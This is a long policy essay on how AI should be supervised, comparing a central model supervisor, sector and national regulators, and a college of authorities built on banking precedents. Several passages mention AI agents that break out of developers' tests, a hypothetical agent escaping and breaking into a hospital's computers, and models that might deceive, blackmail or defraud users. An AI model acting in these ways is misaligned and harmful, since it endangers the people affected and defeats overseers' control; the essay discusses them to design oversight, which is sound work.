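The first argument for having one supervisor rather than several is that few people can test a frontier model properly, and most of them work for the developers. If every financial, medical and national authority tried to hire its own experts, they would compete for the same people and most would end up with too few. A single authority could build a strong team, and other regulators could ask it for help.

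A central supervisor could also examine a model early, whereas a financial supervisor usually first encounters one when a bank starts using it. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that a June 2026 US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. A supervisor with standing access could examine them even earlier. Wills wants supervisors to learn of new capabilities that a developer has discovered but not announced, and to influence the timing of releases so that safety-critical institutions can prepare. Sector regulators would benefit from that warning too.

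If an update to the American model made the lending assistant turn down recent arrivals in Ireland, one change by the developer might fix the Polish firm's assistant and every other product with the same fault. An authority that dealt with banks one at a time could not do that. But a mistaken order to the developer would affect just as many products. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and products that depended on them had to switch to another model or stop working. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. According to Claims Journal, both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems that officials had found.

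Supporters of supervision can fairly reply that these were improvised measures, and that a permanent supervisor with its own experts would have milder options and better information. But its decisions would still rest on one authority's judgement, and nobody else would have the access needed to challenge them. In a letter to the Senate published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asks Congress to set binding federal standards as a minimum and let the states add stronger ones. That would help if the central authority were too lenient, but not if it were too strict.

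The case for a central supervisor is strongest for risks that arise before any product exists. A model may learn to deceive people while the developer is still training it, and its later users will have little ability to detect this. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if a system might blackmail or defraud its own users, "use-based AI regulation plainly makes little sense". The agent incidents of summer 2026 support their argument, because they happened during developers' tests, which a bank regulator has no reason to monitor. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such incidents at Anthropic alone.

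The same incidents count against the narrowest kind of central authority, one that only tests finished models shortly before release, because its officials would have arrived after the break-ins. To have a chance of preventing them, a supervisor would need to know how the developer isolates its tests and who monitors them as they run, so it would have to oversee the company's conduct as well as its models.

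A central supervisor is in a much weaker position when harm depends on how somebody uses a model. It would not know that a bank in Cork was refusing too many recent arrivals unless the bank, a borrower or another regulator told it. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid much of this objection by limiting their proposal to the new risks of the most advanced systems, and they accept that some rules on uses may be necessary. Wills warns against letting a supervisor's mandate expand into areas that other regulators handle better.

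These limits make the proposal more modest and easier to defend, but they leave a gap. If the model is causing the unfair refusals, the Irish financial supervisor can't order the developer to fix it, and a central supervisor focused on catastrophic risks may not see that as its job. Neither Wills nor Ball and Ramakrishnan explain who would then act.

### A FINRA for AI

The plan the Trump administration considered in 2026 would have placed much of this work outside the government. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a similar standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He is chief executive of Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body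 would oversee.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that reached the required scores would count as a frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover signs of deception and dangerous capabilities, such as those in cybersecurity and biology. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

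Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and withhold them from developers, who could otherwise train their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. The body would mainly assess models, whereas FINRA oversees firms. It would encourage developers to vet key staff and keep their systems secure, but in the later stage of Hassabis's proposal only the model review would be compulsory.

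The idea quickly found support, partly because developers wanted something more predictable than the interventions of June. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's proposal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, preferred a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the standards body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

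Its funding is a weakness. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body of this kind could work, but they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues do not consider that enough, because public members can also acquire conflicts of interest. They would bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards but let them pay for shared testing equipment. Research institutes and civil-rights organisations would carry out the evaluations.

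The coalition in ARI's letter wants the government to set the standards itself, because companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Either arrangement would reduce the influence companies have through money. But the evaluators would still need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those staff would come from the developers or hope to work for them.

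Access is a separate problem, because an independent body can evaluate only what a developer lets it see. Evaluators now need the developer's permission for each release and work under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen and colleagues would tie funding and access together in agreements lasting several years, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. These agreements would cover unreleased internal systems. Nguyen and colleagues would also have the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test result can become outdated when the model changes. These two amendments would make the body more like the supervisor that Wills describes.

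Such access would make the body a target for spies, since it would hold information about every developer's most advanced models. Wills raises the same concern about supervisors in general. Nguyen and colleagues propose separate levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. That might limit the damage from a leak, but foreign supervisors would then see only the public ratings unless the United States chose to share more.

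Hassabis hopes that an American body would be a starting point for international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect European and Asian allies to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of such standards. The US measures in June give those allies a reason. According to Claims Journal, the measures blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. An authority in the developer's home country had put its own security first, and host countries had to live with the result. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and protect funding for work on matters such as privacy. The seats would give those governments a voice but no power to stop a decision that harmed them. The wider range of subjects would also make it harder to follow Wills's advice to keep the mandate narrow. No supporter of an American central supervisor has fully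 answered the allies' likely objection, and the EU would still need its AI Office.

The administration did not adopt the plan. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation during the summer, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, said it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire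 outside safety auditors.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December three bills before Congress proposed a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They are a revised FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence to release any advanced model. All three leave stronger state laws in place. A government regulator like this would meet the coalition's main demand, but it would still have to hire from the same small group of experts, and foreign governments would have no more say in its decisions.

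## The case for sector regulators and national authorities

A central supervisor would probably be among the last to learn that a bank in Cork was rejecting too many applications from recent arrivals. Two arguments for keeping power with other authorities start from this weakness. The argument for sector regulators is that harm depends on how people use a model, so an authority that knows lending, medicine or policing should judge the product. The argument for national authorities is that the people a product affects should have an authority that answers to them and can act for them.

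Campaigners often appeal to both expertise and accountability to local voters, but the two arguments support different authorities. A federal bank regulator in Washington knows lending but doesn't answer to Colorado's voters, while Colorado's attorney general answers to them but has no special knowledge of credit risk.

### Judging the product by its use

*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) objects to laws that treat computing power as a proxy for risk. In its analogy, inexperienced teenagers driving a fleet of small Fiats at 90 mph are more dangerous than careful drivers taking large, more powerful Ford pickups through a city at 10 mph. The paper argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, and that a powerful model confined to a research laboratory may do less. The agent incidents of summer 2026, which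 began in developers' own tests, have weakened the claim about laboratory models.

The analogy also leaves out the regulation of vehicles. American states license drivers and set speed limits, but a federal agency sets vehicle safety standards. A regulator that oversaw only drivers would miss defects such as faulty brakes.

A better reason to look at use is that the same behaviour can be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another. In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) describe DBOT, a system they built to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Damodaran gives the same answer if asked about a company twice in a day with no new information, but DBOT may not. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average, and Dhar and Sedoc would trust it much less if that range were 30%. They think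 people might welcome such variation in house design, but not in finance or mental health.

In the lending example, this kind of variation could make an applicant's chances depend on the day the loan officer runs the file. A model supervisor couldn't sensibly set a single limit on variation, because no one limit would suit every product. A financial supervisor could set a limit for loans, and Dhar and Sedoc suggest that financial products might have to disclose how much their answers vary.

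Dhar and Sedoc's experience also exposes a weakness in their conclusion that governments must regulate the use of AI and cannot regulate AI itself. When OpenAI released a model that flattered users less, the assessments of financial markets by their product, DBOT, became more pessimistic. Dhar and Sedoc knew DBOT well and had not caused the change. A regulator of uses could have made them disclose the change or stop using DBOT, but could not have made OpenAI reverse it. Dhar and Sedoc also write that frontier companies have no regulations to comply with, which was no longer true in the EU or California by October 2026.

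An opinion article in Fortune (2026) makes a related case against relying on tests before release, because testers would have to foresee every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools not yet invented. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for drivers and doctors. This is a good objection to a body that examines a model only once, but it has less force against the continuous supervision that Wills proposes.

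Some supporters of use-based regulation, such as the venture capital firm a16z, have money invested in AI companies. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a16z points out that the law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer but has no special regime for making hammers. But AI, unlike a hammer, can change after someone buys it and can act when nobody is using it. Howell (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, arguing that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do the work alone. A government could accept Howell's position and still set up a model supervisor.

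Frazier and Reddie's own remedy depends on developers disclosing which fields their training data covers, where the data came from, how old it is and how the model scores on measures of bias. An industry ratings body, or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would then rate how well the model suits a particular use. They want this because fine-tuning can't fully correct what a model learned in training. A model that learned medicine mainly from North American hospital literature may do badly with records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa, even after fine-tuning. Likewise, if the American model in the lending example learned about credit mainly from American sources, the Polish firm's loan files might not be enough to correct it. The Irish supervisor would need information from the developer to find this out.

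### What a financial supervisor can test

The supervisor can still learn a lot without the developer. Suppose the bank refused 400 of the 1,000 recent arrivals who applied last year, but only a fifth of other applicants. Recent arrivals may have lower incomes or less secure jobs, so the gap doesn't prove that the assistant made mistakes. But the supervisor can use the bank's files to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts.

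It can also find out what happened to the people the bank refused. The bank doesn't know whether they would have repaid, but Ireland's central bank runs the national credit register, which records loans from other lenders. Suppose 150 of the 400 borrowed elsewhere and 145 of them are paying on time. The assistant was then too strict with many of those 150. These figures are weaker evidence about the other 250, because the second lender may have picked the safest applicants.

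Staff reliance on AI recommendations is harder to measure from documents. A bank's policy may require officers to check every recommendation, and the supervisor can test whether they do. It can have the bank insert practice files with an obvious error, such as a salary missing a zero, and count how many officers notice. It can also check how long officers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the recommendation. If they spend 40 seconds on a file and disagree once in 500 cases, their review is probably a formality.

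The supervisor can examine appeals in a similar way, checking whether the bank tells applicants they may appeal, whether a different officer looks at the case, and whether that officer has the authority to approve the loan. A high rate of successful appeals would suggest poor first decisions. A rate of zero might mean that the decisions were good or that the appeals process was useless, so the supervisor would have to read a sample of the files.

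A model supervisor could run a different test, giving the American model thousands of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's time in Ireland. The test might reveal a bias in the model, but the Polish firm's fine-tuning could have removed the bias or made it worse, and the bank's lending policy could have changed the result again. The model supervisor would also have no loan officers to observe and no repayment records.

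The financial supervisor's tests are better at finding harm than at finding its cause. But if loan refusals to recent arrivals rose at three banks in the week the developer updated its model, and the banks used different lending software, the supervisor would have good evidence that the model was the cause. It could then tell the banks to stop using their tools, but it could not tell the developer to correct the model.

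### American bank regulators and generative AI

These tests help applicants only if a sector regulator chooses to run them. The main US bank regulators had a chance to say what they expected of banks that use foundation models when they revised their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The guidance defines a model as any complex quantitative method, such as a formula for credit scores, that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The previous version, issued in 2011, covered how banks should develop, check and monitor such methods.

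The new version excludes AI agents and generative AI, including the foundation models discussed here. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which calls these systems "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another of the three regulators involved, acknowledged in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) that banks' use of models continues to grow in complexity and scope.

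Two opinion articles in American Banker disagree about what the omission means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators have left bankers to sort out many AI problems themselves, especially those involving agents. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues more charitably that the technology changes too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks must still govern it. The bulletin partly supports the more charitable explanation, since the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

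Either way, a bank in Ohio that bought the Polish assistant would get little help from the guidance. If the assistant combined a conventional credit score with a foundation model, the guidance would presumably cover only the score. Regulators still have power over the bank, because examiners could check its lending under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But they have not published a view on how a bank should test a foundation model or what it should demand from the supplier.

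One decision by one country's regulators doesn't show that sector regulators can't do the work. These regulators may have preferred lighter rules, as the lack of enforceable standards for older models suggests. But a government that relies on sector regulators can't assume they will deal with foundation models just because banks use them. In this case, the regulators who know the most about lending said they were waiting because the technology was new.

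### How European governments and Parliament tried to limit the AI Office

In the EU, the argument about territory arose in negotiations over Article 75 of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the same-provider rule, with an exception mainly for products under existing EU product laws. Governments and the European Parliament wanted to limit this power in different ways.

Governments questioned whether the AI Office would be independent enough. The Commission answered, in slides attached to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that the AI Office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same independence requirements didn't apply to it. That may be correct in law, but the concern remains because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A government might reasonably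 want its own authority to be able to act if trade talks made the Commission cautious.

The governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, responded by adding exceptions. Their draft of 12 February 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the EU, 2026), added AI in critical infrastructure to the regulated products that the Commission had already excluded. Three weeks later, the Council circulated another draft that also excluded AI provided by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions. Its main reason, as in the final law, was existing sectoral supervision.

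That reason fits banks well, because financial supervisors already examine them. For police, border authorities and courts, governments probably also wanted to keep Commission officials out of the state's own work. The same draft supports this reading, because it required a national authority to assist the AI Office whenever an investigation involved access to a public body's data or AI system.

Parliament accepted fewer exceptions, mainly for regulated products and critical infrastructure, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a comparison of the two positions by the law firm A&O Shearman. Parliament also wanted to require the AI Office to coordinate with data protection authorities on personal data. But it objected to making the AI Office's power exclusive. A Council of the EU note of 17 April records that Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in where the AI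 Office took no enforcement action.

The governments' exception for financial institutions does not cover a lending tool that the Irish bank buys from the American developer. Under Parliament's proposal, the AI Office would have had the first chance to act on such a tool, and the Irish supervisor could have investigated it if the Office did not act. Parliament's version would therefore have done more for the applicant in Cork, although the governments' list of exceptions was longer.

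Parliament's proposal resembled the 1983 Concordat, which let a host supervisor restrict a foreign bank's office if it doubted the home country's supervision. The proposal would also have created a new dispute over when the AI Office had failed to act, since the Office might have examined a complaint and found nothing wrong, or might not have reached it yet. If national authorities could intervene in both cases, a company the Office had cleared could face 27 further investigations. The Council recognised in its note that the proposal would need more work on the relationship between the EU and national levels.

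The final law keeps the AI Office's exclusive power but includes the governments' longer list of exceptions. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act, but it can't take over the case if the AI Office refuses.

Parliament and the governments also disagreed about sector regulation. Parliament wanted to move more work out of the AI Act by regulating AI in products such as medical devices, toys and machinery mainly through the laws for each product. According to the Council's note, this would largely exempt those products from the Act's high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and lead to legal fragmentation. The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted medical devices to stay under the Act, according to A&O Shearman. So the governments that fought for national authority over banks and police did not want each sector to have its own AI rules.

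### The states' case against federal preemption

In the United States, the question of territory is mainly about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against an attempt to block state AI laws, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025). That November, President Trump asked Congress to try again through the annual defence bill.

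Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed federal preemption of state AI laws in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). They cited the harm from scams, deepfakes and chatbot conversations, especially to children and older people, and said that states had already passed laws against it. A state can also test a protection before the whole country adopts it. The letter's most persuasive argument was that residents would lose the protection they had if Congress blocked state laws without passing its own. According to the Morristown Minute, a local news site, the attorneys general warned that preemption combined with federal inaction "risks disastrous consequences for our communities".

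This argument becomes weaker once Congress passes a good federal law, as at least one attorney general has said. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, Colorado's attorney general writes that the best system would override state authority in most areas but let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. He opposes preemption until such a system exists. Separating rule-writing from enforcement in this way would give companies one set of rules to follow and still let a Colorado official bring a case if the federal government did not.

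More recent statements from the states also allow for a federal model supervisor. Twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 for federal oversight of safety testing and for government-led incident responses with public findings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). They also wanted states to keep the ability to oversee the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘Humans must stay in control’*, reports that the National Governors Association wants a federal framework for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children.

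Some rules would fall on both sides of the governors' division. Suppose a state bars chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The law protects children, which the governors regard as a state task, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply. The draft federal bill described in GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) would override state laws on AI development, and a developer could argue that the chatbot law is one of them.

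The federal government's power to override state laws without Congress is also in dispute. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). For now, the states have real power over developers. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026, while the White House and Congress were discussing a deal on preemption (Tech Times, *Federal AI Preemption Talks*, 2026). A national authority in the EU can't enforce the AI Act's duties for models against OpenAI.

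### Staff, reach and conflicting rules

The most practical objection to relying on many authorities is that they would need too many experts. Copying the AI Office's 36-person unit for advanced models in each of the 27 member states would take 972 people, and copying it in each American state would take 1,800. The Commission also estimated in its slides that the product supervision it wanted to centralise would need 53 additional staff in Brussels, 15 of them moved from other posts, or 117 across the member states, an average of just over four per country. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, so the comparison may be biased in its favour, but 27 authorities would clearly have to duplicate some of the work.

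Supporters of sector regulation reply, with good reason, that a financial supervisor can find unfair loan refusals in Cork without evaluating a frontier model. It needs loan examiners, statisticians and access to the bank. The objection is much stronger against national authorities that want to judge the models themselves. It also applies to the financial supervisor once the evidence points to the model, because somebody must then work out what the developer should change.

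Sector regulators' limited reach is a harder problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists safeguards for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses, making the model resist attempts to bypass its limits, and giving the government access for security tests before release. A banking regulator cannot secure any of these by instructing a bank.

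A financial supervisor has some indirect influence over a model's developer. If it tells banks to stop using a faulty tool, the developer loses business and has a reason to correct the model. A small country has little such influence on its own, and its banks would lose the tool in the meantime. The developer might decide that the correction costs more than those customers are worth.

Ball expects a central government regulator to adapt too slowly, and instead proposes several private bodies that governments would authorise to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. People harmed by that misuse would have fewer ways to get compensation from the developer, which makes local enforcement against downstream providers and deployers more important.

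The third difficulty is that authorities may make conflicting demands. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Most of these laws probably don't contradict one another, but a company that sells across the country has to check. The responsibilities of authorities in one place can overlap too. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of companies that use AI to charge customers different prices for the same product, which can harm the customers' privacy and finances. A privacy regulator and a consumer regulator might each claim the case.

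Companies can meet conflicting national rules more easily by changing an application than by changing the underlying model. Suppose the Irish supervisor forbids lenders to consider how long an applicant has lived in the country, while another country's supervisor requires it. The Polish firm can sell two versions of its assistant with different instructions, much as banks already offer different loans in different countries. If the two supervisors could give such orders to the American developer, it would have to maintain two models, withdraw from one country or apply one country's rule to everybody.

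## The case for a lead supervisor with a college of other authorities

Supervisors may give a developer conflicting orders because they don't know what the others have learned. The Irish supervisor can find out which borrowers a bank turned away, while a model supervisor can find out what changed in the model. Under the third view of AI oversight, one authority would be in charge of the developer and would share information with the others through a supervisory college. No authority would have to give up legal power, so governments might accept a college more readily than a single international supervisor. But because its members keep their powers, a college can't end a dispute that they refuse to settle.

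### How a banking college works

The Basel Committee published its first principles for colleges in October 2010, after the financial crisis. The revised version, *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014), put more weight on sharing information between meetings. It also suggested that home supervisors consider how much a bank matters to a host country when they choose a college's members. For example, a country might account for 1% of a group's business while the group holds a third of that country's deposits.

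The home supervisor convenes the college, chooses its members and coordinates the agenda. For a large group, it often forms a core college of the few supervisors responsible for the main risk-taking companies, which can have as few as two members, and a universal college for a wider set of authorities. The Basel Committee warns that members may share less information as a college grows. Host supervisors outside the college may get separate briefings. An insurance or securities supervisor may attend if the bank has a large business in its field.

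College members usually sign memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements on what information they will share and how they will protect it. Most of these agreements are between two authorities, and none can override a national secrecy law. Members exchange risk assessments, supervisory plans, stress-test results and figures on capital and liquidity, sharing more detail within the core college. The core colleges of the largest groups should meet in person at least once a year and stay in touch through calls, letters and secure websites.

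In a joint risk assessment, each host supervisor describes the risks in the company it supervises, and the home supervisor combines these accounts with its own view of the group. Suppose the Milan bank's Dublin subsidiary starts funding long mortgages with short-term deposits. The Irish supervisor might see this as a local lapse. If the Austrian and Spanish supervisors report the same practice, the Italian supervisor has probably found a group policy. Members of the college can then inspect the bank together or divide the work.

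The college also agrees on what to tell the bank. The home supervisor speaks to the parent and each host speaks to the local company, and their messages should be consistent. A host that can't get information about the group from local managers can ask the home supervisor for it.

For the most important banks, a separate crisis management group plans for failure and takes over coordination when the bank may no longer be viable. The Basel Committee accepts that the moment of handover is not always clear. For banks without such a group, the college should prepare the crisis plan.

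A college has no power of its own. It can't fine a bank, order it to raise capital or overrule a member. A supervisor that delegates an inspection to another keeps all its legal duties. The EU goes further by requiring the supervisors in a college to seek joint decisions on a bank's capital and liquidity. If they fail to agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and the host supervisors decide for the subsidiaries they supervise.

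### What reviews of colleges have found

By March 2015, all but two of the banks on the international list of systemically important banks had a supervisory college, and those two had little foreign business. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2015) used 13 presentations by supervisors who ran or attended colleges to examine how the colleges worked. The supervisors described considerable progress. Host-country supervisors understood the banking groups better and could question senior managers directly, and in one case supervisors from three countries jointly reviewed a large global firm.

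The supervisors were describing their own work, and the exercise was not designed to measure whether colleges were effective, so their complaints are more informative than their praise. Membership caused some of the sharpest disagreements. Hosts outside the core wanted to know what the core had discussed. One home supervisor had confidentiality agreements but shared mostly public information until several hosts said it was of very little use to them. In rare cases, authorities withheld information even after signing a memorandum.

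Preparing for crises was the hardest part of a college's work. Supervisors had to act fast and keep their plans secret, and they found it difficult even to tell other members what they were doing. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) drew on surveys and found some improvement. Yet most host supervisors rated their own contribution to crisis discussions as limited or nonexistent, and home supervisors had a higher opinion of those discussions than hosts did.

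Newer evidence comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that promotes consistent supervision by national authorities. For the EBA's *Supervisory convergence* (2026), staff closely followed six colleges during 2025 and attended nine meetings. They rated cooperation as good overall, but the home supervisor sometimes drove most of the information sharing and asked most of the hard questions, and some papers arrived shortly before the meetings. Members also still discussed each group mainly one company at a time, which is a serious weakness because the main reason to have a college is to see the group as a whole. These six colleges may be worse than average, since the EBA chose them partly for their room to improve.

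The EBA also collected data on 258 colleges of authorities that supervise banks and other financial firms for money laundering. These are separate from the colleges concerned with banks' financial soundness. In the EBA's *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25* (2025), only 19% reported agreeing on a common approach or joint action. Some of the others may have had no common problem to solve, but most of the colleges that EBA staff followed closely did not seriously look for one. Members of one college found a shared problem and acted on it, but did not consider stronger measures when that action proved insufficient. Members evidently found it much easier to exchange information than to act on it together.

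### A college for one frontier developer

Suppose governments set up a college for the American developer in the lending example. Parts of it would resemble existing bodies and proposals. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct regulators, but it covers only one country and does not focus on a single company. EU authorities jointly oversee important technology suppliers to banks. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's proposal to reserve seats for allied governments on an American standards body is also similar, but those governments would be joining another country's regulator.

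Banking practice suggests that the lead should be a model supervisor in the developer's home country. The United States doesn't have one yet, though bills before Congress would create one. In the meantime, the AI Office could run a European college and invite American agencies to attend, then later join the core of a college led from Washington. Hong Kong's monetary authority already runs a regional college for HSBC's main subsidiary there, in addition to the wider college run by the British supervisor.

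| Authority | Place in the college | What it would bring | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model supervisor | Lead | Inspection findings, test results, notice of releases | Evidence of harm in use |
| AI Office | Core | The developer's EU documents, its own evaluations | Findings from inside the developer's American laboratories |
| UK AI Security Institute | Core | Technical tests of dangerous capabilities | Early access to models |
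| California's Office of Emergency Services | Core | Reports of critical safety incidents | Analysis of their causes |
| Financial supervisors | Wider | Loan refusals, repayment records, signs of careless human review | Notice of model changes that could affect lending |
| Medical device regulators | Wider | Reports of injuries and wrong diagnoses | Known weaknesses in medical tasks |
| Data protection and equality bodies | Wider | Complaints and findings of discrimination | An account of the model's part in a decision |

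If each of the 27 EU countries sent a financial, a medical and a data protection authority, they would fill 81 seats, not counting authorities from outside the EU. One bank's college in the 2015 review was already large, with 38 supervisors and no core. Authorities in the same field would therefore have to share representatives, and the EBA could represent the EU's bank supervisors. A country could claim its own seat if it depended heavily on the model, for example if tools based on the model handled more than a tenth of the country's consumer loans. The lead supervisor would need the developer's customer list to check such claims.

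This college would also have to keep one firm's business secrets from another, a problem that banking colleges mostly avoid. The Dublin subsidiary belongs to the Milan bank, so the Italian supervisor has an obvious reason to know about its affairs. The Polish firm only buys access from the American developer and may compete with it, so the firm's supervisor would want a guarantee that the lead would not pass the firm's secrets to the developer.

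### A release and two incidents

Suppose the developer plans to release a new model on 1 October. In early July it tells the lead what it expects the model to be able to do, and the lead asks the other authorities what they want to know. The Irish financial supervisor asks for a test of how the model handles loan applicants with short credit histories. In August the core members divide the work. The British institute tests the model's ability to break into computer systems, the AI Office examines whether it manipulates users, and the lead inspects how the developer isolates its experiments.

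By mid-September they write a joint assessment that also records their disagreements, and the lead sends the developer a single list of concerns. Each authority then decides what to do under its own law, so the European Commission could still restrict the model in the EU after the American lead had accepted it. Shortly before the release, the wider members learn which behaviour is likely to change, so that banks and hospitals can retest their products. The wider members report at the end of October on what they have seen in use, and in January the lead reports on what the developer has corrected.

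Early July is well before the 30-day period in the US executive order of June 2026, which is voluntary anyway, so the calendar would need a new law or the developer's consent. It would also take too much work to follow for every update. The college could reserve the full procedure for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. For the rest, it could require only advance notice and a follow-up report. The report would matter because even a minor update could change who gets a loan.

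Serious incidents need a different procedure. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test one Saturday and breaks into a Danish hospital's computers. The developer calls the lead within hours, and the lead forms a crisis group with the core members and the Danish authorities. The lead has the developer stop the test and preserve the test records while the Danish authorities help the hospital. The AI Office finds out whether any product on sale uses the same model. On Sunday the lead tells the wider members whether the companies they supervise need to do anything.

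Banking supervisors have had trouble deciding when a crisis group should take over, so the written agreement should let any core member convene the group. Otherwise the lead supervisor could delay a meeting that might embarrass an important national company.

The second incident develops slowly. After a routine update, the Irish supervisor notices that a bank is refusing recent arrivals more often. It asks the financial supervisors in the college whether they have seen anything similar, and the Dutch and Portuguese supervisors find the same pattern at banks with different lending software. The lead now has good reason to make the developer investigate, which neither it nor the Irish supervisor would have had alone.

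But if no member has the legal power to order a correction, the authorities may find the cause of the refusals and still be unable to remove it.

### Delay, trust and a dominant lead

A banking college would be too slow for an AI developer if its members relied on scheduled meetings. According to the EBA, about 45% of the anti-money-laundering colleges had agreed to meet once a year, and only 11 of the 258 had ever reported holding an extra meeting. Supporters can reply that authorities don't need a meeting to send a warning, and that a college doesn't stop any of them from acting alone. This is a good answer when one authority has the necessary power, but it is less convincing when several must act together.

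Trust among the authorities is harder to arrange. As the Basel Committee notes, memoranda of understanding are not legally binding or enforceable, so a member that breaks one may lose only the others' goodwill. Supervisors in the 2015 review recommended sending the same representatives to meetings over several years, because people share more with colleagues they know. Bank supervisors had decades of contact to build on, while most AI authorities are new. The American export controls of June 2026 also gave European officials a reason for caution.

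Adding authorities from outside the EU may take time too. Only 57 of the 258 anti-money-laundering colleges had an observer from a non-EU country. The EBA says this is partly because it must first find the foreign authority's confidentiality laws equivalent to the EU's. In an AI college, a small core of members could start work while officials made similar checks on the others. Even supervisors who know each other can fail, and the bank BCCI collapsed although it had a college.

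A stronger objection is that sharing secret information about a model could lead to leaks. A leaked bank report can start a run on one bank, but a leaked method for making a model attack computer systems could be copied anywhere. Most members wouldn't need such details. The Irish supervisor needs to know that an update changed how the model treats short credit histories, but not how the model finds flaws in software. The college could keep the most dangerous findings on the lead supervisor's premises and give the wider membership summaries.

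Those members would then have to trust the summaries, and host supervisors outside the core college complain about this in banking. The AI Act also limits how authorities may use the AI Office's information about products, so legislators might have to write an exception for ordinary bank supervision.

A dominant lead could make all these problems worse, because it would choose the members, set the agenda and know more than any other authority. An American lead might also want an American developer to succeed. Publishing the membership criteria and sharing minutes with authorities outside the core would help, but the best protection is for the other authorities to keep their own powers. An American lead could not easily ignore the AI Office while the Commission could have a model withdrawn from the EU market.

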